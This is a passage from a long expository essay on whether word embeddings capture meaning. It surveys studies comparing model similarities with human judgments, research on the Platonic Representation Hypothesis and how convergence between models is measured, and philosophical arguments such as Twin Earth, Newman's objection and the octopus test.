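A smaller comparison in the same study bears more directly on embeddings. For 48 objects, the researchers derived similarities from two open models' choices and from the cosines between their internal vectors. With Qwen2-VL, the choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70 and the cosines at only 0.42. With Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. A model's humanlike choices are therefore weak evidence that its cosines are humanlike.

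The LLaMA3-70B vectors that did so well on SimLex-999 picked the same odd one out as people 52.4% of the time. Because people do not always agree with each other, Du and colleagues put the ceiling for predicting individual human choices at about 67%. The vectors got a little over halfway from chance to that ceiling.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the human dimensions as a training target to bring multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, closer to people. Its labels for the dimensions include "animal-related" and "red", but also "decay-related or grainy" and "coarse pattern or many things". The scores on each dimension come from people's choices, and researchers then try to describe in a label what the high-scoring objects have in common.

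### Which similarity?

All these tests treat human similarity judgments as a fixed target, but those judgments change with the comparison. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. Fixed similarities can explain this. If tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a table, the formula pairs them 79% of the time. If the third object is instead wine, with a similarity of 2 to tomato and 3 to milk, the figure drops to 21%, although the similarity between tomato and milk is still 2.

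Other cases are harder to explain that way. People understand "bank" differently beside "river" than beside "loan", but a static embedding gives it the same vector in both contexts. Using example sentences from dictionaries to build separate vectors for a verb's different senses improves the match with people's ratings, and the improvement is largest for the verbs with the most senses.

People also rate opposites such as "happy" and "sad" as very dissimilar, probably because comparing them draws attention to the one respect in which they differ. Embeddings put them fairly close together. Opposites make up only about a tenth of the pairs in SimVerb, a large set of verb ratings, but leaving them out raises the correlation between the ratings and one leading embedding from 0.57 to 0.68. But when people rate one feature at a time, opposites come out almost as similar as synonyms. Sahlgren's claim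 that people's notion of similarity covers antonyms is therefore true only for some ways of asking about similarity.

Instructions can specify which relation between objects people should judge. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* reports odd-one-out tasks with 190 objects under three sets of instructions. Some people had to pair the objects that looked most alike, some the ones with the most similar uses, and some the ones they would most likely find together. A model that matched one group perfectly would disagree with the others wherever their judgments differed from that group's.

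The form of the question matters for models too. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 language models on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, the models listed whatever came to mind for each of 293 nouns, and the researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings, social life, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. The best model's profile of the words correlated with people's at 0.37, while the profiles of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. But when the researchers asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named features, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better at the ratings but no better at the free lists.

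The models in this recent result included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The ceilings come from averages over groups of people, so a single person would also fall short of them, but that is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two tasks. The models evidently had much of the information about feelings and the senses, but when they were not asked for it, they did not use it as people do.

Human similarity judgments have a common core, even though the question people are asked determines which parts of it count. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used people's judgments of which words were closest in meaning to build a three-dimensional map of 30 words. The map predicted new judgments with 75% accuracy, which was as often as two people agreed. Different tasks revealed much the same structure in people, but not in the language models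 of the time.

### What people do with a word

Even perfect agreement with human similarity judgments would cover only a small part of what people can do with a word. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), Lake and Murphy granted that language models were fairly good models of word similarity, but argued that a theory of word meaning must also explain how people describe what they see, choose words to suit their goals and beliefs, follow instructions, combine concepts in new ways, and change their beliefs in response to what others say.

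In one of Lake and Murphy's examples, Marjorie cannot come to a reception "because of Fred". When Todd asks who Fred is, she says Fred is her dog. Todd can then work out that somebody has to feed Fred and let him out. He could not work this out just from knowing that "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "truck". On their account, a word gives access to a concept that is connected to the person's other knowledge and, through perception and action, to things in the world. This is why someone who hears "watch out for the car!" looks for a car and steps back onto the pavement.

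The five abilities are out of date as a list of things machines cannot do. Current multimodal models describe photographs, follow long instructions, and could easily explain Marjorie's absence. But these models do far more than compare word vectors, so their success does not weaken Lake and Murphy's argument that similarity is an incomplete account of meaning. It also supports the view that using a word well takes more than having a position in a space of words.

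### Carrying information about meaning

Word vectors carry information about meaning. Someone who has the vectors can do far better than chance at predicting which words people will call similar, which animals they think are large and which words they find pleasant. This strongly supports the correlational reading of the distributional hypothesis and refutes the view that text can convey nothing about perception or feeling.

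The fourth step needs more than this, because a vector can carry information about a word's meaning without being that meaning, just as the mercury in a thermometer is not the temperature. Extracting the information also takes prior knowledge. Grand and colleagues could infer sizes from the vectors because they already knew what "small" and "large" meant.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* offers a reason to be less cautious. It argues that if the representations of a text-only model don't differ measurably from those of a model that also has perception, there is little basis for claiming that perception matters for the question at hand. This is a sensible rule for choosing between models of human behaviour. But the tests above do find differences, and even if they didn't, predicting people's judgments about a word perfectly would not by itself show that a model had recovered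 the word's meaning.

Human ratings are also a limited standard of truth, because they reflect what people believe about things as well as how they use words. If most people overestimate how dangerous sharks are, word vectors that match their ratings perfectly will reproduce the error.

One of the words Wu and colleagues tested was "shouter". Before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini rated it fairly evenly across the senses and parts of the body. Afterwards, its ratings peaked clearly for hearing and the mouth, as people's ratings do. The model had become much better at predicting what people associate with the word, but the word's meaning in English had not changed.

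## Whether different models converge on one representation

Another way to check an embedding is to compare it with one that a different program learned from different data. Agreement would support the third step of the argument, that training leaves one underlying meaning. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives this step its best modern support, because it predicts agreement even between models of text and models of images.

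Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks arranged pictures more similarly than the weak models did. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled an image model's arrangement of the pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks, and that larger networks are both better at finding a good representation and more strongly biased toward simple ones.

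### Events and their observations

Their formal argument concerns an idealized world consisting of a sequence of discrete events drawn from a probability distribution. Models receive only observations of these events, such as images or texts. Each kind of observation is one-to-one, so an event always produces the same image and no two events produce the same one.

1. A program receives pairs of images. Some pairs come from events close together in time, and others pair images at random.
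2. The program learns a vector for each image so that the dot product of two vectors shows which kind of pair they form. This is called contrastive learning, and word2vec does much the same with words.
3. If the world is smooth enough for vectors to fit it exactly, the best dot product for two images is their PMI plus a constant.
4. Because images and events match one-to-one, two images occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them. The PMI of the images is therefore the PMI of the events.
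5. The same reasoning applies to texts. Both programs end up with the same table of dot products, apart from a constant, although neither has had any of the other's data.

Even in this ideal world, the models converge on a table of which events tend to happen close together. That table describes the meaning of a word only if the word is a perfect label for one event, and "bark" can label two. Suppose that 10% of events are a dog barking, 10% are someone touching the bark of a tree, and 10% involve a leash. By chance, 1% of neighbouring pairs would combine barking with a leash and 1% would combine tree bark with a leash, but the actual figures are 4% and 0.25%. In images, the PMI with a leash is log 4 ≈ 1.39 for barking and log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 for tree bark. A text that uses "bark" for both has a single PMI, log(0.0425/0.02) ≈ 0.75. The image and text tables therefore differ, and more data would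 not make them match.

Huh and colleagues present the model as just one candidate for what networks converge on, and they say the proof holds strictly only if observations lose no information. For example, words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information, and they found that more detailed captions aligned better with images. In a small test on real data, they learned vectors for colours from the colours that occur together in photographs, and got roughly the same layout as from text.

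### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between models with a mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they found the k nearest neighbours under each model, counted how many appeared in both lists, and divided by k. The score is the average over all items. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the text model | Share in common |
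|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, leash | 0.5 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, leash | 0.5 |
| leash | rope, wolf | dog, cat | 0 |
| rope | leash, wolf | leash, dog | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5, the same as chance. Each item has four possible neighbours, so two lists of two chosen at random would share half their entries on average. In general, the average expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n items and lists of k neighbours.

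Huh and colleagues used 1,024 picture-caption pairs and k = 10, which makes the chance score about 0.01. The best-matched pair of language and image models scored 0.16, about 16 times chance, but shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

### How size inflates agreement

Larger models could also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, the width and depth of a network.

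Width is the number of entries in each vector, and it mainly affects global measures, which compare whole arrangements. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common, compares all the similarities between items under one model with all those under the other. Suppose two unrelated models each represent 1,024 items as vectors of 1,000 standardized numbers. The million covariances between the two sets of numbers each differ slightly from zero by chance, with an average square of 1/1,023. Squares cannot cancel, so they add up to about 977 instead of zero. Even after CKA adjusts for scale, the chance score grows with the ratio of dimensions to items, which went as high as 8 in Huh and colleagues' comparisons. The chance score for shared neighbours depends on k and the number of items but not on width.

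Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs of layers. The highest of 384 chance scores will usually be well above their average, and deeper models have more pairs to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with what they call null calibration.

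1. Shuffle the captions so that the pictures and captions no longer correspond.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, as in the real comparison.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold t that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Turn the real score s into (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and so does a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02.

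They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between the CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Global convergence thus largely disappeared, though not entirely, while agreement about neighbours still grew with capability. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with identical arrangements would also agree about neighbours.

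### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only a few vehicles, any sensible model will place a photograph of a car near the other vehicles. With millions of pictures, an image model can match the photograph to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car, so the two models can reasonably choose different cars.

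*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama by adding more candidate neighbours.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance would give when picking ten neighbours from 15 million items. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at any level of detail. When they compared two language models or two image models in the same way, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not by itself explain the drop. Agreement between text and images held steady when they kept k at 1% of the collection. With 15 million items, that means 150,000 neighbours, so agreement shows little more than a shared broad category.

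They then tested where the agreement stops, using photographs in labelled classes and long written descriptions. When they kept only the three strongest patterns in each model's vectors, the two models' similarities had a correlation of 0.75. Adding the weaker patterns lowered it to 0.55. Each weaker pattern brought a model's similarities closer to those from its full vectors, so these patterns were not noise. Longer descriptions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Among six language models, agreement on the order of similarity within a class was 0.94 to 0.98. Text models have thus converged on fine detail that image models do not share.

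Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models still align better with vision. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, alignment levelled off among models stronger than those in the 2024 study. The upward trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to text prediction. Part of the original agreement also depended on pairing each picture with exactly one caption, and scores fell when the researchers used up to 12 images per caption or 11 captions per image. They attribute that fall mostly to a flaw in the measure, because a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture with the same caption.

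### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper separates the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The more links two models' trees share, the more the models agree.

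After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed beyond chance on both the neighbours and the trees, and both kinds of agreement generally grew with model size. Across the pairs, the two agreement scores had a rank correlation of 0.97. You et al. conclude that relations between items converge globally as well as locally. This is a useful correction, but the tree partly measures local structure too. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so a high correlation between the two scores is partly a result of how they are defined.

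They then required the models to agree on distances too. If two models share a link but give it lengths a and b, after adjusting for scale, the link counts as

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 1, a 10% difference in length leaves a link worth 0.91. At τ = 0.1 it is worth 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 almost nothing.

| Strictness | Neighbour agreement that remains | Tree agreement that remains |
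|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ penalizes any mismatch more, and a tolerance that rejects a 10% difference is severe. It is more informative that the advantage of larger models faded as the rule tightened. Larger models agree more about which things go together, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on how far apart those things are.

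### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "local". Gröger et al. treat the ten nearest of 1,024 items as local. Koepke et al. reply that ten is about 1% of the collection, so the score measures coarse categories. They argue that the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that vanishes both reflect the same coarse overlap. You et al. used the same 1,024 items, so their finding about relations does not answer this objection.

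The studies also address different questions. Gröger and colleagues test whether agreement rises with capability, while Koepke and colleagues measure how much agreement there is. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA no longer rises with capability once it is calibrated, but it can still be high. In the photograph experiment, the calibrated CKA between text and images was 83–92% of the level between two image models. On a measure that ranks all the similarities, the figure was only 51–58%.

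Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose an explanation for why models agree more about which objects are neighbours than about the distances between them. They suppose that each object has a few attributes and that models learn the same attributes but weight them differently. Suppose "dog" shares three attributes with "wolf" and one with "leash". A model that weights each attribute at 1 gives similarities of 3 and 1. Another might weight the three shared with "wolf" at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and the one shared with "leash" at 1.2, giving similarities of 1.8 and 1.2. Both models put "dog" closer to "wolf", but by a margin of 2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Unless the weights are extreme, objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in every model.

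The fifth step of the argument uses the model's figure for a pair of words to correct a speaker, but models agree least on these figures. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Convergence is therefore weakest for rare words like "banyan", which a speaker would have most reason to consult a model about.

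### What the training pairs have in common

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a convergence theorem for a family of models that learn by giving similar vectors to paired inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. The theorem assumes a finite world in which every observation determines the state behind it. If an image model and a text model learn from pairs that relate the same states, and the best solution is unique up to a rotation, then the two models are solving the same problem in different coordinates, and their vectors differ only by a rotation. If the pairs differ, the theory limits how far apart the models can end up.

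They also show that predicting the next token amounts to pairing the start of a document with its continuation. The two parts share a subject and also the writer's choice of words, which no picture contains. By contrast, two captions of the same scene by different people share mainly the scene.

This difference had a large effect. On the 1,024 Wikipedia items, a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of descriptions, reached 0.184 with DINOv2, while the best language model tested, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. On the same corpus, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to match a model trained on such pairs. The levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues found is therefore not a limit of text itself. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement independent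 models reliably reach.

This is good support for the idea that a model can learn the structure of scenes from text. But it is a problem for the view that the shared representation is a word's meaning, because the best way to reach that representation was to train the model to ignore which words people chose. Ideally, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" would get the same vector, and any difference between them would be treated as irrelevant.

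### Translating without a dictionary

If two models have nearly the same arrangement, it should be possible to match them up without knowing which items correspond, much as two maps can be aligned by the shape of the coastline. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that give a whole passage one vector. Their program, vec2vec, learned from two sets of a million vectors, each from a different model and different passages. It was trained to translate one model's vectors into vectors indistinguishable from the other's, to recover the original vectors when translating back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

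To test it, they translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors from the second model (800 for tweets) belonged to the same passage.

| Translation | Test passages | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 99% |
| GTR to E5 | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 84% |
| GTR to E5 | Tweets | 53% |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 1% |
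| Granite to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 35% |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0% |

The first result is remarkable because the untranslated vectors of those two models had a cosine of about zero. But several translations to and from CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as captions, did little better than chance. On medical records, the GTR-to-E5 translations still had an average cosine of 0.82 with the right answers, almost the same as on the Wikipedia material, but they hardly ever identified the right record. Medical records are probably so alike that a vector can be close to the right one and even closer to hundreds of others.

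The method was also fragile. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Results fell to roughly chance when they removed any one of the main training goals or didn't tune the settings. One translation was right 92% of the time with a million vectors from one of the models, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. Two arrangements match if a translation between them succeeds, but they may also match if it fails, because the search for a translation may have gone wrong.

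Word embeddings in different languages provided an earlier case. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe how Guillaume Lample and colleagues rotated one language's vectors until a program could no longer tell them from the other's, then refined the match using word pairs the method itself had found. For English with Spanish or Italian, the resulting dictionaries were as good as or better than those from methods that start with known translations. The researchers had to correct for "hubs", words that are near neighbours of a great many others. The approach could also fail on less similar languages, such as English and Finnish. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues got more reliable results by first matching words according to their patterns of similarity to other words. Even a perfect rotation would not remove differences such as that between French "mouton"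 and English "sheep".

A rotation can also map a single word's vector from a text-only model to a vision-language model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. A rotation fitted on some words also worked approximately for others. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image, the second model identified a different object there, so the match affects what models do. But vision-language models also learn their words from people, so the two models were not independent sources for what a word means.

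### The world, people and methods

Models may agree for at least three reasons. They may reflect the same world, they may learn from people who describe it in similar ways, or their training methods may produce similar representations whatever the data. Only the first explanation fits the Platonic hypothesis, and the philosophical objections to that hypothesis apply even if the explanation is correct.

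The evidence that shared structure comes from the world is clearest in models that don't learn from human descriptions. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven models of how atoms interact, built with different designs and data, represent the surroundings of atoms in very similar ways and preserve the trends of the periodic table. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal* reports a similar result for 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Physics is a likely source of the common structure, although the models may also share training methods.

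People always shape how words are used. Ramidi and Scharp note that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including the words for "serpent" and "monster". Since dragons don't exist, the match must come from shared stories and pictures. People shape photographs too. They choose what to photograph, usually from eye level, with cameras that record the light human eyes can detect. Editors paired the Wikipedia pictures with captions they thought belonged with them.

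Two programs that compress similar co-occurrence tables could also agree because their methods discard the same kinds of information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Null calibration removes the agreement that two models would show on mismatched items. It cannot separate the other causes of agreement, because shuffling the captions breaks every link between the items, whether that link came from the world or from people's habits.

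### An experiment to separate the causes

Ramidi and Scharp propose testing convergence in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true state of affairs and can produce images, sounds and texts from it. They also suggest comparing data from different cultures and species. Comparing English with Spanish is a poor test because their speakers share a planet, a biology and a good deal of culture.

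A simulation could go further and give pairs of models only one thing in common.

| The two models share | The two models differ in | Agreement would point to |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated world | Describers and training methods | The world |
| The describers' habits | World and training methods | People's ways of describing |
| Training methods | World and describers | The methods |

For the first row, researchers would compare the vectors for the same events. For the other two rows, they would compare the vectors for the same words, because the events would differ. They would also need enough items to test fine distinctions, given what happened to the neighbour score at 15 million.

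Another condition would test the third step directly. Two groups of describers could live in the same simulated world and use every word the same way except "blick", which one group applies to all birds and the other only to birds that fly. Models trained on the two groups' texts might represent nearly every other word the same way but differ on "blick". Ten models trained on the combined text might all represent "blick" the same way without matching either group's use of it.

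## From shared structure to reference and content

Suppose researchers overcame every difficulty so far and found one structure of similarities between words that all good models share. The fourth step of the argument is that this structure is what the words really mean. For that to be true, the structure would have to determine what each word refers to and what each vector represents, which philosophers call its content. Several arguments, some much older than word embeddings, suggest that structure alone cannot do this.

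### Two planets with the same texts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam distinguished two things people call meaning. A term's *extension* is the set of things it is true of, and its *intension* is the concept that goes with it. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different intensions. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) argued that what is in a speaker's mind does not determine a word's extension.

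Putnam's example is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and rain are made of a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about "water", yet one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Putnam argues that people use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff their community calls water, and it may take centuries to find out what that is.

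The example applies directly to embeddings.

1. In 1750, the two planets could have produced exactly the same texts.
2. The same texts, program and random seed produce the same vectors.
3. "Water" referred to different liquids on the two planets.
4. So the vectors do not determine what "water" refers to.

A larger model would not help, because the texts contain no difference for it to find.

Modern texts do mention H₂O, and expert information like this could help separate the vectors of words that differ in reference. In another of Putnam's examples, people on Twin Earth make their pots from molybdenum and call it "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell their pots from ours. If each planet's corpus included metallurgists' writing, the melting point given for "aluminum" would differ between the two, so the vectors could differ. But "melting" and "degree" are also words, and their reference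 needs explaining too. Texts also cannot contain a fact that nobody has discovered, even if that fact already determines what a word refers to.

A defender could also give up reference and say that "water" had the same meaning on both planets because it expressed the same concept. Putnam thought concepts contained too little to determine meaning. He had the same concept of elms and beeches and could not tell them apart, but he still meant elms when he said "elm". A corpus contains the information Putnam lacked, since botanists write different things about the two trees, and we can reasonably think of an embedding as something like the pooled concept of many writers. Twin Earth is a problem for recovering "true meaning" if that is a fact about the world, but not if it is a parameter in a statistical model, because the parameter is the same on both planets.

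### A spoon, the Moon and Belgium

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had proposed that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it.

Two collections have the same structure, in Newman's sense, if we can pair off their members so that two members of one collection are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group. Neither the dots nor the relation of being joined by a line has to resemble what it represents.

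1. To know only the structure of some things is to know that *some* relation arranges them in a certain pattern, without knowing which relation.
2. For any collection with the right number of members, there is a relation that arranges it in that pattern.
3. So to know only the structure is to know only how many things there are.

Suppose a model places "dog" close to both "wolf" and "leash", but "wolf" and "leash" far apart. Without the labels, we have three points, one of which is close to the other two. A spoon, the Moon and Belgium can have the same structure, with any of the three in the middle.

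| Relation between two things | What takes the place of "dog" |
|---|---|
| One fits in a kitchen drawer and the other does not | The spoon |
| One is on Earth and the other is not | The Moon |
| One has a parliament and the other does not | Belgium |

Nothing in the three points themselves makes them represent dogs, wolves and leashes. Knowing the exact cosines would not change this, because we could assign the same three numbers to pairs of these objects.

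Newman rejected two versions of the obvious objection that these relations are silly. The first version allows only "real" relations, as opposed to bare lists of pairs. But having a parliament is a real feature of Belgium, and Newman showed that relations of this kind are always easy to construct. The second allows only important relations. Newman answered that if we know only the relations' pattern, we cannot compare their importance.

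A better reply is to say which relation we mean, and Newman agreed that claims about a "given, definite, relation" can be informative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* makes a similar point by distinguishing two readings of the objection. On one, we know only how many objects there are. On the other, we know how the objects are related but not which objects they are, which is far from trivial. The finding that colour-word vectors are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves is informative in this way, since it could have been false. But the researchers supplied the colours and chose to compare them by how different they look.

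Even when the relation is known, more than one way of matching words to things may fit. The vectors for the months form a loop, and a perfectly regular loop of twelve points fits the calendar in 24 ways, because January can be any of the twelve points and the months can run in either direction. A whole vocabulary is much less symmetrical and might fit the world in only one good way, but someone would still have to specify which relations in the world it should fit. Newman's objection does not undermine "true meaning" in the statistical sense, because a parameter can be just a pattern of relations.

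### Horses in poor light

Perhaps causes can determine what a network's state represents, even though structure cannot. A state might represent dogs because dogs, or pictures of them, produce it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor identified a difficulty with this idea, known as the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies this problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

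1. A state that dogs usually cause can have other causes, such as a horse in poor light.
2. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", so it is correct when the horse causes it.
3. But mistaking a horse for a dog is an error, and a theory of representation has to allow for errors.
4. So causes alone do not determine what a state represents.

Agreement between models does not solve the disjunction problem. Suppose two image models both group a dim photograph of a horse with photographs of dogs. An alignment score counts this as agreement whether both models have made the same mistake or both have a category that includes dim horses. Landau and Keren suggest that the chance agreement found by Gröger and colleagues shows the practical side of this problem. But the two problems differ, because calibration can correct for chance agreement, while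 the disjunction problem would remain even if two models agreed perfectly.

The most influential reply is *teleosemantics*, which ties content to function. A state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs, and if a horse triggers that state, the state is in error. In the original versions, these functions come from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions that come from learning and feedback, so a neural network could acquire them through training.

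In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies Shea's approach to structure. Matches between structures are easy to find, as Newman showed. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies. On Williams's account, a match gives a system content only if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal structure and the system's success depends on how well that structure matches the thing represented.

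Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that gives some evidence for the first condition. They found that a language model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital by adding a certain vector partway through its processing. When they added the same vector as the model was about to name China, it answered "Beijing" instead. Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so this mechanism is at most part of how the model works.

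The second condition depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people write. Williams argues that initial training rewards only predicting text, so the structure that explains the model's success may be the structure of text, which happens to resemble the structure of the world. Later training on people's ratings of answers selects for things like truth, so it could give a model's states content about the world.

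Static embeddings have no such later stage. Training rewards word2vec for telling word pairs that occur in text from made-up ones. On Williams's account, its vector for "dog" therefore most plausibly represents how people use the word alongside other words. This is again "true meaning" in the statistical sense, and it is connected to animals only through what people write.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form (the marks or sounds of a language) has no way to learn meaning. In their best-known example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself.

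1. The octopus has only the signals and the patterns among them.
2. The islanders use "coconut" for coconuts, but nothing in the signals connects the word to a coconut.
3. So the octopus cannot learn what "coconut" refers to.

Bender and Koller also thought the octopus would be exposed when an islander asked for something new, such as how to make a weapon against a bear out of sticks. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that most people would have no good answer either, so a bad answer would show inexperience with bears rather than a limit of text. Current language models can also give sensible advice about bears, which weakens this part of the argument. The part about reference doesn't depend on it, because the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit, however well it writes about coconuts.

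*The Singleton Fallacy* accepts something close to this. It distinguishes three kinds of understanding: structural (how expressions combine), referential (what they correspond to in the world) and social (what other people intend). It says language models trained on text have only structural understanding, but objects that critics treat understanding as a single thing that models lack altogether. Researchers remain divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

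Ramidi and Scharp reply that if the octopus had a camera, it could compute vectors for its photographs and try many transformations until the arrangement of the photographs matched that of the islanders' words. It could then produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. This could work in principle, though attempts to match text models with picture models in this way have often done little better than chance. But the camera gives the octopus contact with the world, which the first premise rules out. The reply shows that text may contain nearly all the structure needed, so that a little contact with the world could connect many words to things, but not that the structure refers to anything without that contact.

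The octopus can therefore learn one part of "true meaning" as a shared convention, namely which words English speakers put together. It misses the other part, which is what things they use those words for.

### Learning which expressions are equal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, replaced the octopus with a mathematical model. They began by granting that text contains clues to its own meaning. For example, programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3", and most of these tests are true. Likewise, a reader can learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that both descriptions refer to the same cat. Merrill and colleagues gave an imaginary learner unlimited clues of this kind by letting it check whether any two expressions had the same value in any given context.

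This is enough if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. They call this condition *strong transparency*. The learner proceeds in three steps.

1. List every possible string of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Go down the list until a string has the same value as the expression.
3. Represent the expression by that string's position in the list.

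The first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so they get the same representation. In general, two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

Even after working out which expressions mean the same, the learner has not worked out what any of them means or refers to. If every expression that now stands for eight stood for Belgium instead, all the answers about equality would be the same, and so would the representations.

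Without strong transparency, the learner can fail altogether. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that contain a constant M, which is finite in some of them and infinite in one. The learner can test whether 1 is less than M, then 2, and so on. If it stops after a million tests and the answer has always been yes, M could be infinite or 1,000,001. Any representation the learner settles on will give a wrong answer in at least one of these languages.

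Natural language is not strongly transparent, because the values of "she" and "bark" depend on context. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that language models learned to evaluate expressions reliably in an artificial logic language with strong transparency, but did substantially worse when that property was removed.

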